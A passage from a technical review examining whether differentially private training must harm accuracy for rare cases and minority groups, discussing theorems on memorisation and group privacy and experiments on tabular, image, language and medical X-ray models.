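The argument that private learning must fail rare cases holds for very rare cases under a strict privacy budget. It weakens rapidly as the number of similar records grows, so it applies to some rare diseases but not to a whole ethnic group.

### Why accurate models rely on single records

Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) gives the main support for the second premise. It treats a dataset as a mixture of many types of case, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. Each type has a single correct label, which may be hard to infer from the other types. The learning algorithm has no advance information about how common each type is.

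Suppose a hospital has $n$ training scans, and one looks unlike all the others. It may be an anomaly that no future patient will match, or the only example so far of a type that makes up about one in $n$ patients. Nobody can tell which from a single scan. The best strategy is to memorize its label, because doing so does no harm if the scan is an anomaly, while ignoring it means misclassifying later patients of that type if the type is real.

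Feldman measures how far a model memorises the label $y_i$ of record $x_i$ by comparing training with and without that record:

$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i\mid \text{trained with } i]-\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i\mid\text{trained without } i].$$

Here $h$ is the trained model. The central theorem gives the cost of getting such records wrong. If $W$ is the number of types that appear once in the training data and that the model still mislabels, then

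$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\text{best possible error}+\tau_1\,\mathbb E[W],\qquad \tau_1=\frac{\mathbb E[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb E[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}.$$

The expectations in $\tau_1$ run over the possible frequencies $\alpha$ of a type, and $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a type that has appeared exactly once. $\tau_1$ is large when many types have frequencies near $1/n$, which is what Feldman means by a long tail. In one example with 50,000 types and 50,000 records, each type's frequency is proportional to one over its rank, and about 17% of the records are the only ones of their type. With ten classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and a model that does not fit these records has an error about seven percentage points higher.

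Experiments support the theory for images. Feldman cites work by Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot in which the images that private models got wrong were outliers or atypical examples. In a later study, Feldman and Zhang removed memorised images from the training data, and accuracy fell significantly. They also found many pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the training image made the model much less accurate on the test image. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports similar support from language tasks but says it is unclear how far the proofs that memorisation is necessary apply to typical datasets. According to *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), memorisation can also help a model handle combinations of rare features. If so,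 limiting memorisation could also reduce accuracy on cases that don't closely resemble any single record.

### How many similar records are enough

The definition of differential privacy covers one record at a time, but it also implies a weaker limit for several. Suppose $k$ training patients share a rare condition. Let $D_0$ be the dataset without them, and add them back one by one to get $D_1,\dots,D_k$. Each addition multiplies the probability of any set of results $S$ by at most $e^\varepsilon$ and adds at most $\delta$, so

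$$\Pr[M(D_k)\in S]\;\le\;e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_0)\in S]+\delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

This property is called group privacy. Let $S$ be the set of models that diagnose the condition correctly, and ignore $\delta$ for now. With $k=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the factor $e^{k\varepsilon}$ is about 4.5. If a model trained without the three patients can only guess among ten equally likely diagnoses, it is right 10% of the time. A private model trained with them can then be right at most 45% of the time, so its error rate is at least 55%, whereas a non-private model could memorize the answer.

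With $k=1{,}000$ the factor is $e^{500}$, or about $10^{217}$. No probability can exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out.

When there are only two equally likely answers, taking $S$ to be the set of models that get the answer wrong gives a more useful bound. A model trained without the $k$ records is wrong half the time, so the inequality implies that a model trained with them has an error rate of at least $\tfrac12e^{-k\varepsilon}$.

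| Similar training records | Minimum error, $\varepsilon=0.5$ | Minimum error, $\varepsilon=1$ | Minimum error, $\varepsilon=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 30% | 18% | 0.02% |
| 3 | 11% | 2.5% | Practically 0 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.002% | Practically 0 |
| 1,000 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

A simple private method achieves exactly these rates. For each type of case, it subtracts the number of records with the second answer from the number with the first and adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$. It predicts the first answer if the result is positive and the second if it is negative. Adding or removing one record changes only one difference, and by 1, so the full list of predictions satisfies $\varepsilon$-differential privacy. If all $k$ records of a type have the correct answer, the noise reverses the prediction with probability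 $\tfrac12e^{-k\varepsilon}$.

Even with a lenient budget, DP-SGD can reduce accuracy for a lone patient more than the last column might suggest, because it usually limits the influence of each record more tightly than its quoted $\varepsilon$ implies. The 61% cap that Gomez and colleagues calculated for attacks on an image classifier at $\varepsilon=8$ also applies to predictions. If a model trained without a patient's record would be right 10% of the time, adding the record can raise that to 61% at most. If the full privacy curve is roughly Gaussian, three similar records would raise the cap above 99.9%. Even at $\varepsilon=8$, then, the privacy guarantee can force DP-SGD to fail a patient whose record is unique in the data, but probably not one with a few close matches.

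### A theorem about the gap between common and rare cases

In *How unfair is private learning?*, Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) extend Feldman's approach from overall error to gaps between groups. In their model, a fixed number of common types make up most of the population, while $N$ rare types share a small probability $p$ equally. The dataset has $m$ records, and both $N$ and $m$ grow towards infinity with a fixed ratio $c=N/m$. Each rare type therefore has $p/c$ training records on average. They measure unfairness as the error on the rare types minus the error on the whole population.

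One of their theorems applies to any private method with $\varepsilon<1.11$ and $\delta<0.01$ that makes no mistakes on types it has seen more than once. For some populations, such a method has an overall error below 2.5%, but its error on the rare types is at least 50 percentage points higher.

However, privacy causes very little of that gap. The proof sets $c=10$, so there are ten rare types for every training record, and it assumes that no label has more than a 10% chance of being right for a rare type. If rare types make up 2% of the population and have ten equally likely labels, only about 0.2% of those types appear in the training data. Any method, private or not, must guess the labels of the rest and will be wrong 90% of the time. A non-private model that memorizes every record would have a gap of about 88 points, and privacy could add at most 0.2 points to it. The theorem shows that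 a private model can be accurate overall and useless for rare cases, but in this example an ordinary model is almost as bad on those cases.

Another result in the paper isolates the effect of privacy better. It applies to types with up to

$$s_0=\left\lfloor\min\left(\frac{\log 2}{\varepsilon},\;\log\frac{1}{2\delta}\right)\right\rfloor$$

training records, and assumes that the labels of other types give no clue to a type's own label. If the likeliest label has probability $q$, a private model mislabels such a type with probability above $(1-q)/3$. With two equally likely labels, that is one in six. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the result covers types with up to six records, but at $\varepsilon=1$ it covers only types with none. With $\delta=10^{-5}$, it never covers a type with more than ten records, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

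From this, Sanyal and colleagues derive a lower bound on the gap for a wider range of private methods:

$$\text{gap}\;\ge\;(1-p)\left[\frac{1-q}{3}\,\gamma_0-p_1\right].$$

Here $p_1$ is the highest error rate that the method allows on types with more than $s_0$ records, and $\gamma_0$ is a lower estimate of the share of rare types with $s_0$ records or fewer. With two equally likely labels, the bound cannot exceed about 17 points. It also counts types that never appear in the data, which a non-private model would get wrong too.

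The paper's experiments partly fit the theory. One divided about 160,000 celebrity photographs into small subgroups by 11 attributes. The accuracy gap between the rarest subgroups and everyone else widened as $\varepsilon$ fell. On CIFAR-10, where atypical images served as the minority, and on a dataset of law students, the gap also widened at first. It then shrank at the strictest privacy budgets because the models had become inaccurate for everyone.

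The researchers then divided the photographs by a different set of 11 attributes, which gave subgroups very similar in size to the earlier ones. This time private training did not produce the large gap for small subgroups. The number of records is therefore not enough to predict the harm. The theory also assumes that types are unrelated, so it leaves out whatever a model can learn about a small subgroup from everyone else's records.

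### Why the argument does not reach large groups

The privacy guarantee can force errors on three patients with a rare condition, but not on a demographic group of thousands just because it is a minority. For the 500 training images of the rare digit in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment, the minimum error from group privacy is practically zero, yet DP-SGD's accuracy on that digit was 20 points lower than without privacy. Losses like this must come from the algorithm, the data or the tuning.

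Algorithms with the same privacy guarantee can need very different numbers of records to be accurate on a rare type. To illustrate their theory, Sanyal and colleagues describe a method that flips each training label at random and then takes a majority vote within each type. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ it flips 47.5% of the labels. By a standard normal approximation, a type needs about 1,100 records before this method's error falls to 5%. The method that adds Laplace noise to the counts needs about 23. Label flipping can protect people even from whoever trains the model, but a hospital that already holds the records may not need that.

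Both methods assume that someone has already sorted the records into types that each have one answer. A real model must learn which features of a scan matter, which can take much more data with privacy than without it. Sanyal and colleagues cite proofs that, for some learning tasks, private methods need arbitrarily more records than non-private ones. Even a well-designed private method could therefore lose accuracy on a large group whose outcomes follow a complicated pattern. Group privacy implies only that the group's size does not make such losses inevitable.

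A large group can also contain many rare cases. Feldman calculates the added error for ten-class problems in which privacy or some other constraint limits memorisation to 0.5 on the scale above. For differential privacy, that limit corresponds to $\varepsilon=\log 6\approx1.8$.

| Types in the group | Records from the group | Best possible error | Error added by limited memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
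| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

A group with a fifth of the records, or with five times as many types, loses about twice as much accuracy. Private learning can therefore make some loss unavoidable even for a minority with 10,000 records, but the loss falls on its rarest members. A hospital would need to know how many training patients resemble a given patient in the ways that affect the diagnosis.

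### Why exact fairness is impossible

Another argument does not depend on rarity. In *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) argued that differential privacy can rule out exactly equal false-positive and false-negative rates between groups, even if the learner knows the whole population. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in the proof. The example meant to be unfair gives both groups a true-positive rate of 100%. Agarwal then used a different proof to establish a stronger result for pure differential privacy ($\delta=0$).

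Consider a lender that requires every model its training method could ever produce to be fair.

1. Changing one record can shrink the probability of a model by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, which never takes it to zero. By changing records one at a time, one can turn any dataset into any other. A model that is possible on one dataset is therefore possible on all of them.
2. Each possible model must then be fair for every population the lender might face.
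3. Suppose a model approves some people and refuses others. Then there are two people from different groups whom it treats differently. In a population made up of people like these two, it approves everyone in one group and refuses everyone in the other. If most of those it refuses would repay and most of those it approves would default, the model is plainly unfair.
4. Only models that give everyone the same answer remain, and those are useless.

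Agarwal's theorem holds for all the common measures of group fairness, even if the lender requires only that error rates be close, not equal. To avoid the theorem's conclusion, the lender must also accept a small chance that training produces an unfair model.

The impossibility proof needs only a probability above zero, however small, that training produces an unfair model. With 10,000 records and $\varepsilon=1$, changing every record could reduce a model's probability by a factor of $e^{10{,}000}$, or about $10^{4343}$. A training method can therefore make unfair models so unlikely that nobody will ever see one. Cummings and colleagues prove that a private learner can be accurate and approximately fair with high probability, and give an efficient algorithm that is private, approximately fair and useful. In *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2018) designed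 two algorithms that combine differential privacy with equalized odds, which means equal true-positive and false-positive rates. Agarwal notes that both algorithms use a $\delta$ above zero, which the impossibility theorem does not cover. Hospitals and lenders lose little by giving up exact equality, since even a non-private model trained on a finite sample would rarely achieve it.

### When privacy can change fairness only slightly

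Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, prove a reassuring result for simpler models. Let $F_a$ be a fairness measure for group $a$, such as its accuracy minus the accuracy for everyone. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they show that with high probability

$$\left|F_a^{\text{private}}-F_a^{\text{non-private}}\right|\;\lesssim\;\chi_a\cdot\frac{\Lambda\sqrt d}{\mu\,n\,\varepsilon}.$$

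The fraction limits how far privacy can move the model's $d$ weights. It is inversely proportional to the number of training records $n$, so doubling the data halves the bound. $\Lambda$ is the maximum length of a gradient, and $\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the loss. The factor $\chi_a$ measures how sensitive predictions are to small changes in the weights. It is large when the model is nearly undecided about many people, which fits the earlier finding that noise harms borderline cases most.

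Mangold and colleagues computed the bound for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, at $\varepsilon=1$, using a version of private training that adds noise once, to the finished weights. Privacy could change the difference between a group's accuracy and overall accuracy by at most 9.8 points with 182,339 celebrity records, and by at most 0.26 points with 1,498,050 census records. Both limits hold with 99% probability. The 9.8-point limit is too loose to be reassuring, but in the private models they trained, the difference changed less than the bounds allowed.

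The theorem requires a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction and so has a single lowest point. Neural networks don't satisfy this. The version of DP-SGD in the proof also doesn't clip gradients, because the proof assumes that none is longer than $\Lambda$. The theorem therefore doesn't account for the distortion from clipping, which caused much of the harm in the digit experiments.

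The theorem is compatible with Feldman's argument. Suppose a strongly convex model has a separate weight for each type of case. The $k$ records of one type can move its weight by about $k\Lambda/(\mu n)$, while the privacy noise in that weight is about $\Lambda/(\mu n\varepsilon)$. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore $k\varepsilon$, the same product as in group privacy. When $k\varepsilon$ is small, the model's predictions for that type are close to the decision boundary, so $\chi_a$ is very large and the bound guarantees nothing. In a model with only a few weights, the non-private version cannot memorise rare cases either, so privacy adds little error on them. The bound limits only the change that privacy makes, and the non-private model may already be very unfair.

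Part of the proof applies to neural networks. Any two models with similar weights have similar fairness, provided small changes in the weights have a limited effect on the predictions. But the proof also needs a good bound on how far private training moves the weights, and Mangold and colleagues leave that problem open for neural networks. Xu and Chen's theorem avoids this problem, but only for a small two-layer network. For the large networks that hospitals use to read scans, no theorem yet shows how much of a group's loss a better private method could avoid, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

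## How often the effect appears, and on which measures

Private training severely harmed small groups in some experiments since 2019, but in others the larger group was probably harmed more. These experiments therefore do not support the claim that private training generally harms minorities. The results also depend on how well the researchers tuned the private model and on whether they measured accuracy or AUROC.

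### Small imbalances and loose budgets

The minorities in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments made up at most a few per cent of the data. Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2020), in *Neither Private Nor Fair*, asked whether the harm occurs only with such an extreme imbalance. They took a network already trained on a large public image collection and trained it further to recognise smiles in 30,000 celebrity photographs. They varied the share of photographs showing men from 0.1% to 30%, and the privacy budget from a strict $\varepsilon=1.15$ to a very loose $\varepsilon=16.2$.

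The paper's introduction reports about 5 points more disparity between women and men at both $\varepsilon=4.98$ and $\varepsilon=16.2$ when 30% of the photographs were of men. When only 30 of the 30,000 photographs were of men, the disparity was 52 points at $\varepsilon=4.98$ and 19 points at $\varepsilon=16.2$. A 52-point gap means the model was right about fewer than half of the men, which is worse than chance. The test set may have contained too few men for a reliable estimate.

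The gap in this study hardly changed as the men's share fell from 30% to 1%, and it grew sharply only at 0.1%. If imbalance were the main cause, a model trained on 300 men should have done much worse on men than one trained on 9,000. The steady gap of a few points suggests that men's smiles were harder for the model to recognise. Later papers nonetheless cite the study as evidence that even a mild imbalance causes harm.

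Up to that extreme, the strictest budget produced the gap closest to the non-private model's, but it greatly reduced overall accuracy. With 10% men, overall accuracy was 71%, compared with 92% without privacy. Even the very loose budget lowered overall accuracy by four points. Farrand and colleagues also used batches of only 32 photographs, and larger batches might have reduced the harm.

### Choosing settings for private training

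Many early studies chose settings that worked well without privacy and then added clipping and noise. Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, argued that this made private training look more harmful than it needs to be. They trained small networks on five datasets of personal records. For each dataset, they compared the best non-private model, a private model with the same settings, and a private model with separately tuned settings. The table shows the AUROC gap, in points, between the best-off and worst-off combinations of sex and race.

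| Dataset and outcome | Non-private | Private, same settings | Private, own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 12.6 | 22.3 | 18.4 |
| ACS Income (income) | 25.5 | 35.0 | 22.3 |
| ACS Employment (employment) | 34.0 | 31.3 | 20.7 |
| LSAC (passing the bar exam) | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| COMPAS (re-arrest) | 11.6 | 13.0 | 8.2 |

The private models with their own settings had smaller gaps than the non-private models on three datasets and larger gaps on two. Their overall AUROC was 0.3 to 3.8 points lower. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues concluded that DP-SGD does not systematically widen the differences between groups.

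Their other measures also mostly improved. The demographic parity gap shrank on all five datasets, though that measure ignores whether predictions are correct. Some of the subgroups were probably tiny. On the Adult dataset, the largest difference in error rates between subgroups was exactly 80 percentage points in all ten runs of the tuned private model, which suggests that this difference depended on a handful of people.

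Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, made a similar case for images. They started from networks trained on public images, used very large batches, tuned the noise level carefully and averaged the weights during training. At $\varepsilon=8$, their best private model correctly classified 88.5% of test images from ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes, which was 1.4 points below the same network without privacy. Their private chest X-ray models had AUROC gaps between demographic groups similar to those of non-private models.

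They also trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, where privacy reduces accuracy much more. The non-private model reached 93% and the private one, at $\varepsilon=8$, reached 81%, with larger differences between classes. When the researchers stopped training a non-private model early, at about 80% accuracy, its worst class was about as inaccurate as the private model's.

In this comparison, the private model was no more unequal than an equally inaccurate ordinary model. Privacy may still have done harm, because a hospital that decides against private training would use the fully trained model.

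Private models did worse on very small classes than non-private models with the same overall accuracy. When Berrada and colleagues kept only a tenth of the cat photographs, about 500, the private model was right about 75% of the time overall but never predicted "cat". With a quarter of the cat photographs, it did about as well on cats as non-private models of similar accuracy. Cars are easier to recognise, but with a tenth of the car photographs the private model still did much worse on cars than equally accurate non-private models. Berrada and colleagues accept that a group may need some minimum size before private training works as well for it as ordinary training does.

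Their experiments also show that a single training run can be misleading. They trained 50 models at each privacy budget, changing only the random seed, and accuracy on each class varied so much that it was unclear which class had the lowest accuracy. In some runs, 82% of the model's "cat" predictions were correct, but it found only 45% of the cats. A model that predicts "cat" too rarely tends to predict "dog" too often, and another run can produce the opposite error. Averaging the weights over the course of training made the results vary much less.

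### A wider test on six datasets

Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested whether tuning reliably removes the harm. They used six datasets and compared two groups in each, with $\varepsilon=5$. They tried up to 384 combinations of learning rate, batch size, training length and other settings for private models, and up to 128 for non-private ones, training five models for each combination.

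The table gives the gaps in points. "Same" means a private model that reuses the best non-private settings apart from the clipping bound, and "own" means a private model whose settings come from its own search. In the "same" columns, a dagger marks a statistically significant increase over the non-private gap.

| Dataset and groups | Accuracy gap, non-private | Same | Own | AUROC gap, non-private | Same | Own |
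|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: women, men | 11.3 | 12.0† | 11.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| LSAC: women, men | 2.0 | 2.2 | – | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| COMPAS: women, men | 4.9 | 11.5† | 2.7 | 0.8 | 2.4† | 0.7 |
| ACSEmployment: with and without vision difficulty | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 4.5† | 4.3 |
| CelebA: with and without glasses | 5.4 | 9.1† | 9.3 | 3.3 | 8.7† | 7.3 |
| MNIST: digits 2 and 8 | 8.8 | 33.4† | 36.3 | 0.1 | 1.2† | 1.3 |

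The missing LSAC figure is probably a misprint in the paper, which gives a gap of 9.2 points but lists it as an improvement on 2.2.

With the same settings, private training reduced overall accuracy on every dataset. It widened the accuracy gap on Adult, COMPAS, CelebA and MNIST, but not on LSAC or ACSEmployment. The AUROC results differed on two datasets, with the gap widening on ACSEmployment but not on Adult. The gap in area under the precision-recall curve widened on LSAC as well.

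Results on ACSEmployment depended heavily on the clipping bound. With the worst bound Demelius and colleagues tried, overall accuracy fell from 83% to 66% and the accuracy gap grew to 8.8 points.

The five models for each setting shared one test set, so the significance tests account for variation between training runs but not for which examples happened to be in the test set. The researchers also ran dozens of tests without correcting for their number, so a few of the significant results may be due to chance. The 25-point increase on MNIST is far too large to be due to chance. The 0.7-point increase on Adult would matter little in practice even if it is real.

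### Which group lost more

The table shows the size of each gap but not which group did worse. For Adult and COMPAS, the larger group seems to have lost more, based on other figures in the paper.

In the Adult dataset, 12% of women and 31% of men earn more than $50,000 a year. A model that always predicted the lower income would be right for 88% of women and 69% of men, so women are almost certainly the group with higher accuracy. If women make up 32% of the test set, as they do in the data overall, the published averages imply that private training with the same settings lowered men's accuracy from about 82.0% to 81.1%, and women's from 93.2% to 93.0%.

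The COMPAS result arose because the private models, with the same settings, leaned heavily towards predicting "no re-arrest", and at least one predicted nothing else. A model that always predicts "no re-arrest" is right about the 61% of women and 50% of men who were not re-arrested. This 11-point gap is close to the 11.5 points in the table. By the same arithmetic as for Adult, men lost at least 12 points of accuracy and women lost at most about five, although men make up 81% of the data.

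The harm almost certainly fell on the small groups in CelebA (people wearing glasses, 7% of the photographs) and MNIST (the digit 8, which the researchers had deliberately made rare). By accuracy, only these two of the six datasets clearly fit the usual account, in which a small and difficult group loses most. Demelius and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Xu, Du and Wu in which over-represented groups lost more when their gradients were longer on average. This agrees with the theory that a group's size and the length of its gradients both matter.

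### How accuracy and AUROC can disagree

Accuracy depends on the decision threshold and AUROC only on ranking, so a change in the scores can improve one and worsen the other.

Suppose group B contains two sick patients and two healthy ones, and the model diagnoses disease when its score is above 0.5. Group A has perfect accuracy and a perfect AUROC with both models.

| Model | Scores of the sick in B | Scores of the healthy in B | Accuracy in B | AUROC in B |
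|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-private | 0.45 and 0.40 | 0.30 and 0.20 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Private | 0.90 and 0.30 | 0.40 and 0.20 | 75% | 0.75 |

The non-private model ranks both sick patients above both healthy ones, but all four scores are below the threshold, so it misses both cases of disease. The private model detects one case but scores the other sick patient below a healthy one, so it ranks only three of the four sick-healthy pairs correctly. With the private model, the accuracy gap falls from 50 points to 25, while the AUROC gap grows from zero to 25.

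The two problems need different remedies. Lowering the threshold for group B to 0.35 would make the non-private model right about all four patients, but no threshold would make the private model right about more than three. At a threshold of 0.5, however, a clinic would miss fewer cases with the private model, so a report that gave only one of these measures could lead the clinic to the wrong choice.

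Something similar seems to have happened on ACSEmployment. The paper's other fairness figures for that dataset are identical whether the researchers selected the model by accuracy or by AUROC, so both gaps apparently describe the same models. On Adult those figures differ, so the disagreement there may come partly from comparing models with different settings.

### What tuning achieves and what it costs

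In the experiments by Demelius and colleagues, tuning improved the private models' overall performance on all six datasets. It narrowed the accuracy gap on Adult, LSAC and COMPAS, but COMPAS was the only dataset where it removed a harm that private training had caused. It didn't improve any fairness measure on ACSEmployment. On MNIST, the tuned private model was two points more accurate overall, but its gap between the digits was still 36 points.

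Demelius and colleagues also reanalysed the results of Santana de Oliveira and colleagues. Private models with reused settings had a significantly larger AUROC gap than non-private ones on only two of the five datasets, ACS Income and Adult. Tuning removed the difference on ACS Income but not on Adult. The other three datasets provide little evidence about whether tuning can remove the harm, because private training had not significantly widened the gap on them before tuning.

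Tuning is still worthwhile, because across the full range of settings, the more accurate private models usually had smaller accuracy gaps. Settings that worked well without privacy gave unpredictable results once the researchers added clipping and noise. Some were good for both accuracy and fairness, while others were much worse for both. Demelius and colleagues doubt that also tuning for fairness would help much more, because the gaps varied little among the most accurate private models.

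But tuning uses the private records again, so it adds to the privacy budget. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues trained each final model at $\varepsilon=5$ but estimated the total at 27. Their search split the data into five parts and used each part in four training runs at $\varepsilon=5$, which added $4\times5=20$. Choosing among the settings added 2, and the final model added 5. By the conventional tiers, a total of 27 offers little formal protection. Demelius and colleagues report $\varepsilon=5$, which does not include their search.

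Reusing settings from a non-private model also weakens the privacy guarantee, because those settings depend on the private records and no noise was added to limit what they reveal. The actual leak may be small. Demelius and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xiang, Wang and Wang that found hardly any leakage from tuning in practical situations, far less than the theory allows. Even so, a hospital that tunes on its patients' records and reports only the privacy budget of the final run claims more protection than it has proved.

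### Language models and synthetic data

Researchers have also looked for group effects in private language models, though they often measure stereotypes rather than errors. Islam, Wang and colleagues found in *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* (2024) that private fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to sensitive text, can make it harder for the model to tell positive from negative examples involving protected groups. The size of the effect depended on both the dataset and the privacy budget. *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) found that private fine-tuning increased gender bias, and that adding copies of the training sentences with the gendered words swapped reduced the bias, whether or not the fine-tuning was private.

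Training a model privately from the start may have a different effect. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026), Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu tested VaultGemma-1B, a language model that Google trained from scratch at $\varepsilon=2$. One test used pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, where one version fits a stereotype about men's and women's jobs. VaultGemma gave the stereotyped version a higher probability in 50.3% of pairs, compared with 58.8% and 62.1% for two non-private Gemma models.

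The results were mixed when the models wrote text of their own. On one set of prompts, VaultGemma's writing showed the smallest difference in regard for men and women. On another, the difference in positive and negative tone between the sexes averaged 2.2 points for VaultGemma and 0.4 for each of the other models. When the researchers asked the models to predict credit risk or re-arrest from a person's record, all three performed close to chance, so those results can't be used to compare how the models treat different groups.

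Privacy may not be the only reason VaultGemma showed weaker stereotypes. One of the non-private models came from a newer family, and the other was twice as large. VaultGemma was also slightly worse at choosing a sensible sentence over an unrelated one, and a weaker model may learn weaker associations of every kind.

A hospital or lender can also train a generator with differential privacy to produce synthetic records, then train an ordinary model on them. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro in which privacy narrowed the differences between groups in some cases and widened them in others. Privacy changed both the groups' shares of the synthetic records and the accuracy of models trained on those records.

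Noise can favour small groups. Farrand and colleagues cite a study which found that dividing public money using census data with added noise would give small districts more than they would receive without the noise, and large districts less. A likely reason is that noise can make small population counts negative, and correcting these raises small counts on average. The same correction could increase a rare group's share of a synthetic dataset. But the extra records would contain no real information about the group, so a model trained on them would not necessarily make better predictions for its members.

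## Evidence from medical models

If private models learn little from unusual records, they should perform much worse in medicine, where many patients are unusual. *Chasing Your Long Tails* (Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of 250 million patients in which 10% of people with diabetes or depression, and almost 25% of those with high blood pressure, had a course of treatment that no other patient shared. Some studies did find large losses in performance, but a private chest X-ray model first trained on other hospitals' X-rays loses only a few points of AUROC. The losses tend to be largest for patients whose images are hard to read, and these patients are not always a small group.

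### Intensive-care records and a failed X-ray model

Suriyakumar and colleagues used 21,877 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. Their models predicted which patients would die in intensive care, which would stay more than three days and which would need a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They also trained a network to detect 14 findings in 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, where 50 is no better than chance.

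| Task | Model | Non-private | ε above 150,000 | ε between 0.6 and 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Logistic regression | 82 | 76 | 60 |
| Death | Neural network | 79 | 59 | 53 |
| Long stay | Logistic regression | 69 | 66 | 60 |
| Long stay | Neural network | 67 | 63 | 61 |
| Vasopressor | Logistic regression | 90 | 87 | 77 |
| Vasopressor | Neural network | 88 | 86 | 68 |
| X-ray findings | Neural network | 84 | 51 | 49 |

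Among the intensive-care tasks, predictions of death worsened most. Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of deaths in the data. They give the same explanation for the collapse in performance on X-rays, where each finding appears in few images.

That explanation does not fit the X-ray result. The model performed no better than chance even with ε at about 174,000, a privacy budget too loose to guarantee anything in practice. A requirement that loose cannot force a model to fail, so the cause must be the training method or its settings. Later teams trained private X-ray models that work well with ε below 1. The study also relies on the failed model to conclude that a larger dataset does not reduce the performance lost to privacy, so that conclusion is unreliable too.

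Suriyakumar and colleagues found that private training hardly changed the gaps between white and Black patients in intensive care, or between men and women in the X-ray data. They compared AUROC, rates of positive predictions, sensitivity (the share of true cases that a model detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly identifies as healthy). They suspect that the overall loss of performance hid any difference. They are surely right about the X-rays, because the private model did no better than chance on them.

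### Whose records shape a private model

Since the usual measures showed so little, Suriyakumar and colleagues also examined whose data the predictions depended on. They used influence functions, which estimate how the loss on one test patient would change if a given training patient counted for slightly more or less. A group's influence is the sum of these effects over its training patients. It is positive if the group's records helped the prediction and negative if they made it worse. The method needs a convex loss, so they applied it only to logistic regression, and only to predictions of death.

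In the non-private model, the most helpful records came from patients who had died, although deaths were rare. In the private model at $\varepsilon=3.54$, the most helpful records came from patients who had survived. The study reports that the most helpful group for Black test patients similarly changed from Black training patients to white ones.

The averages behind the claim about ethnicity are less clear. They describe influence on Black test patients, with the standard deviation after each figure.

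| Model | White training patients | Black training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Non-private | 0.48 ± 1.39 | 0.44 ± 2.19 |
| Private | −0.40 ± 4.10 | 0.12 ± 1.45 |

After private training, Black patients' records still slightly improved predictions for Black patients on average, while white patients' records worsened them. The spread of white patients' influence nearly tripled, while the spread for Black patients shrank. The figures therefore support only the claim that predictions for Black patients came to depend more on white patients' records, including both those that helped and those that harmed. Clipping would produce this effect because it limits every record to the same maximum influence, so a group's influence depends mostly on how many records it has.

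If the signs of approaching death are the same in both groups, a model can learn them from either, so greater dependence on the majority does not necessarily make predictions worse. It could do so if the signs differ, or if doctors treated the groups or recorded their data differently. The private model here had an AUROC of only 60%, so it is poorly suited to showing such effects. Influence functions also assume that training has reached the lowest possible loss, which noisy training generally does not.

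### A large clinical X-ray collection

Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) reported far better results in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*. They used 193,311 chest X-rays of 45,016 patients from the university hospital in Aachen, Germany, where radiologists had labelled every image by hand. They first trained a small network with 4.9 million weights, without differential privacy, on 210,652 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. They then trained it with DP-SGD on 153,502 of the Aachen images and tested it on the rest.

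Averaged over eight diagnoses, AUROC was 89.7% without differential privacy, 87.4% at $\varepsilon=7.89$ and 83.1% at $\varepsilon=0.29$. The results by age suggest that the smallest group does not necessarily lose the most.

| Age | Training images | AUROC, non-private | AUROC, ε = 7.89 | AUROC, ε = 0.29 | Points lost at ε = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 4,279 | 91.6 | 89.7 | 86.5 | 5.2 |
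| 30–59 | 42,340 | 91.0 | 89.0 | 85.2 | 5.8 |
| 60–69 | 36,882 | 89.7 | 87.3 | 83.0 | 6.7 |
| 70–79 | 48,864 | 88.7 | 86.3 | 81.7 | 7.1 |
| 80 and over | 21,137 | 88.2 | 85.5 | 81.3 | 6.9 |

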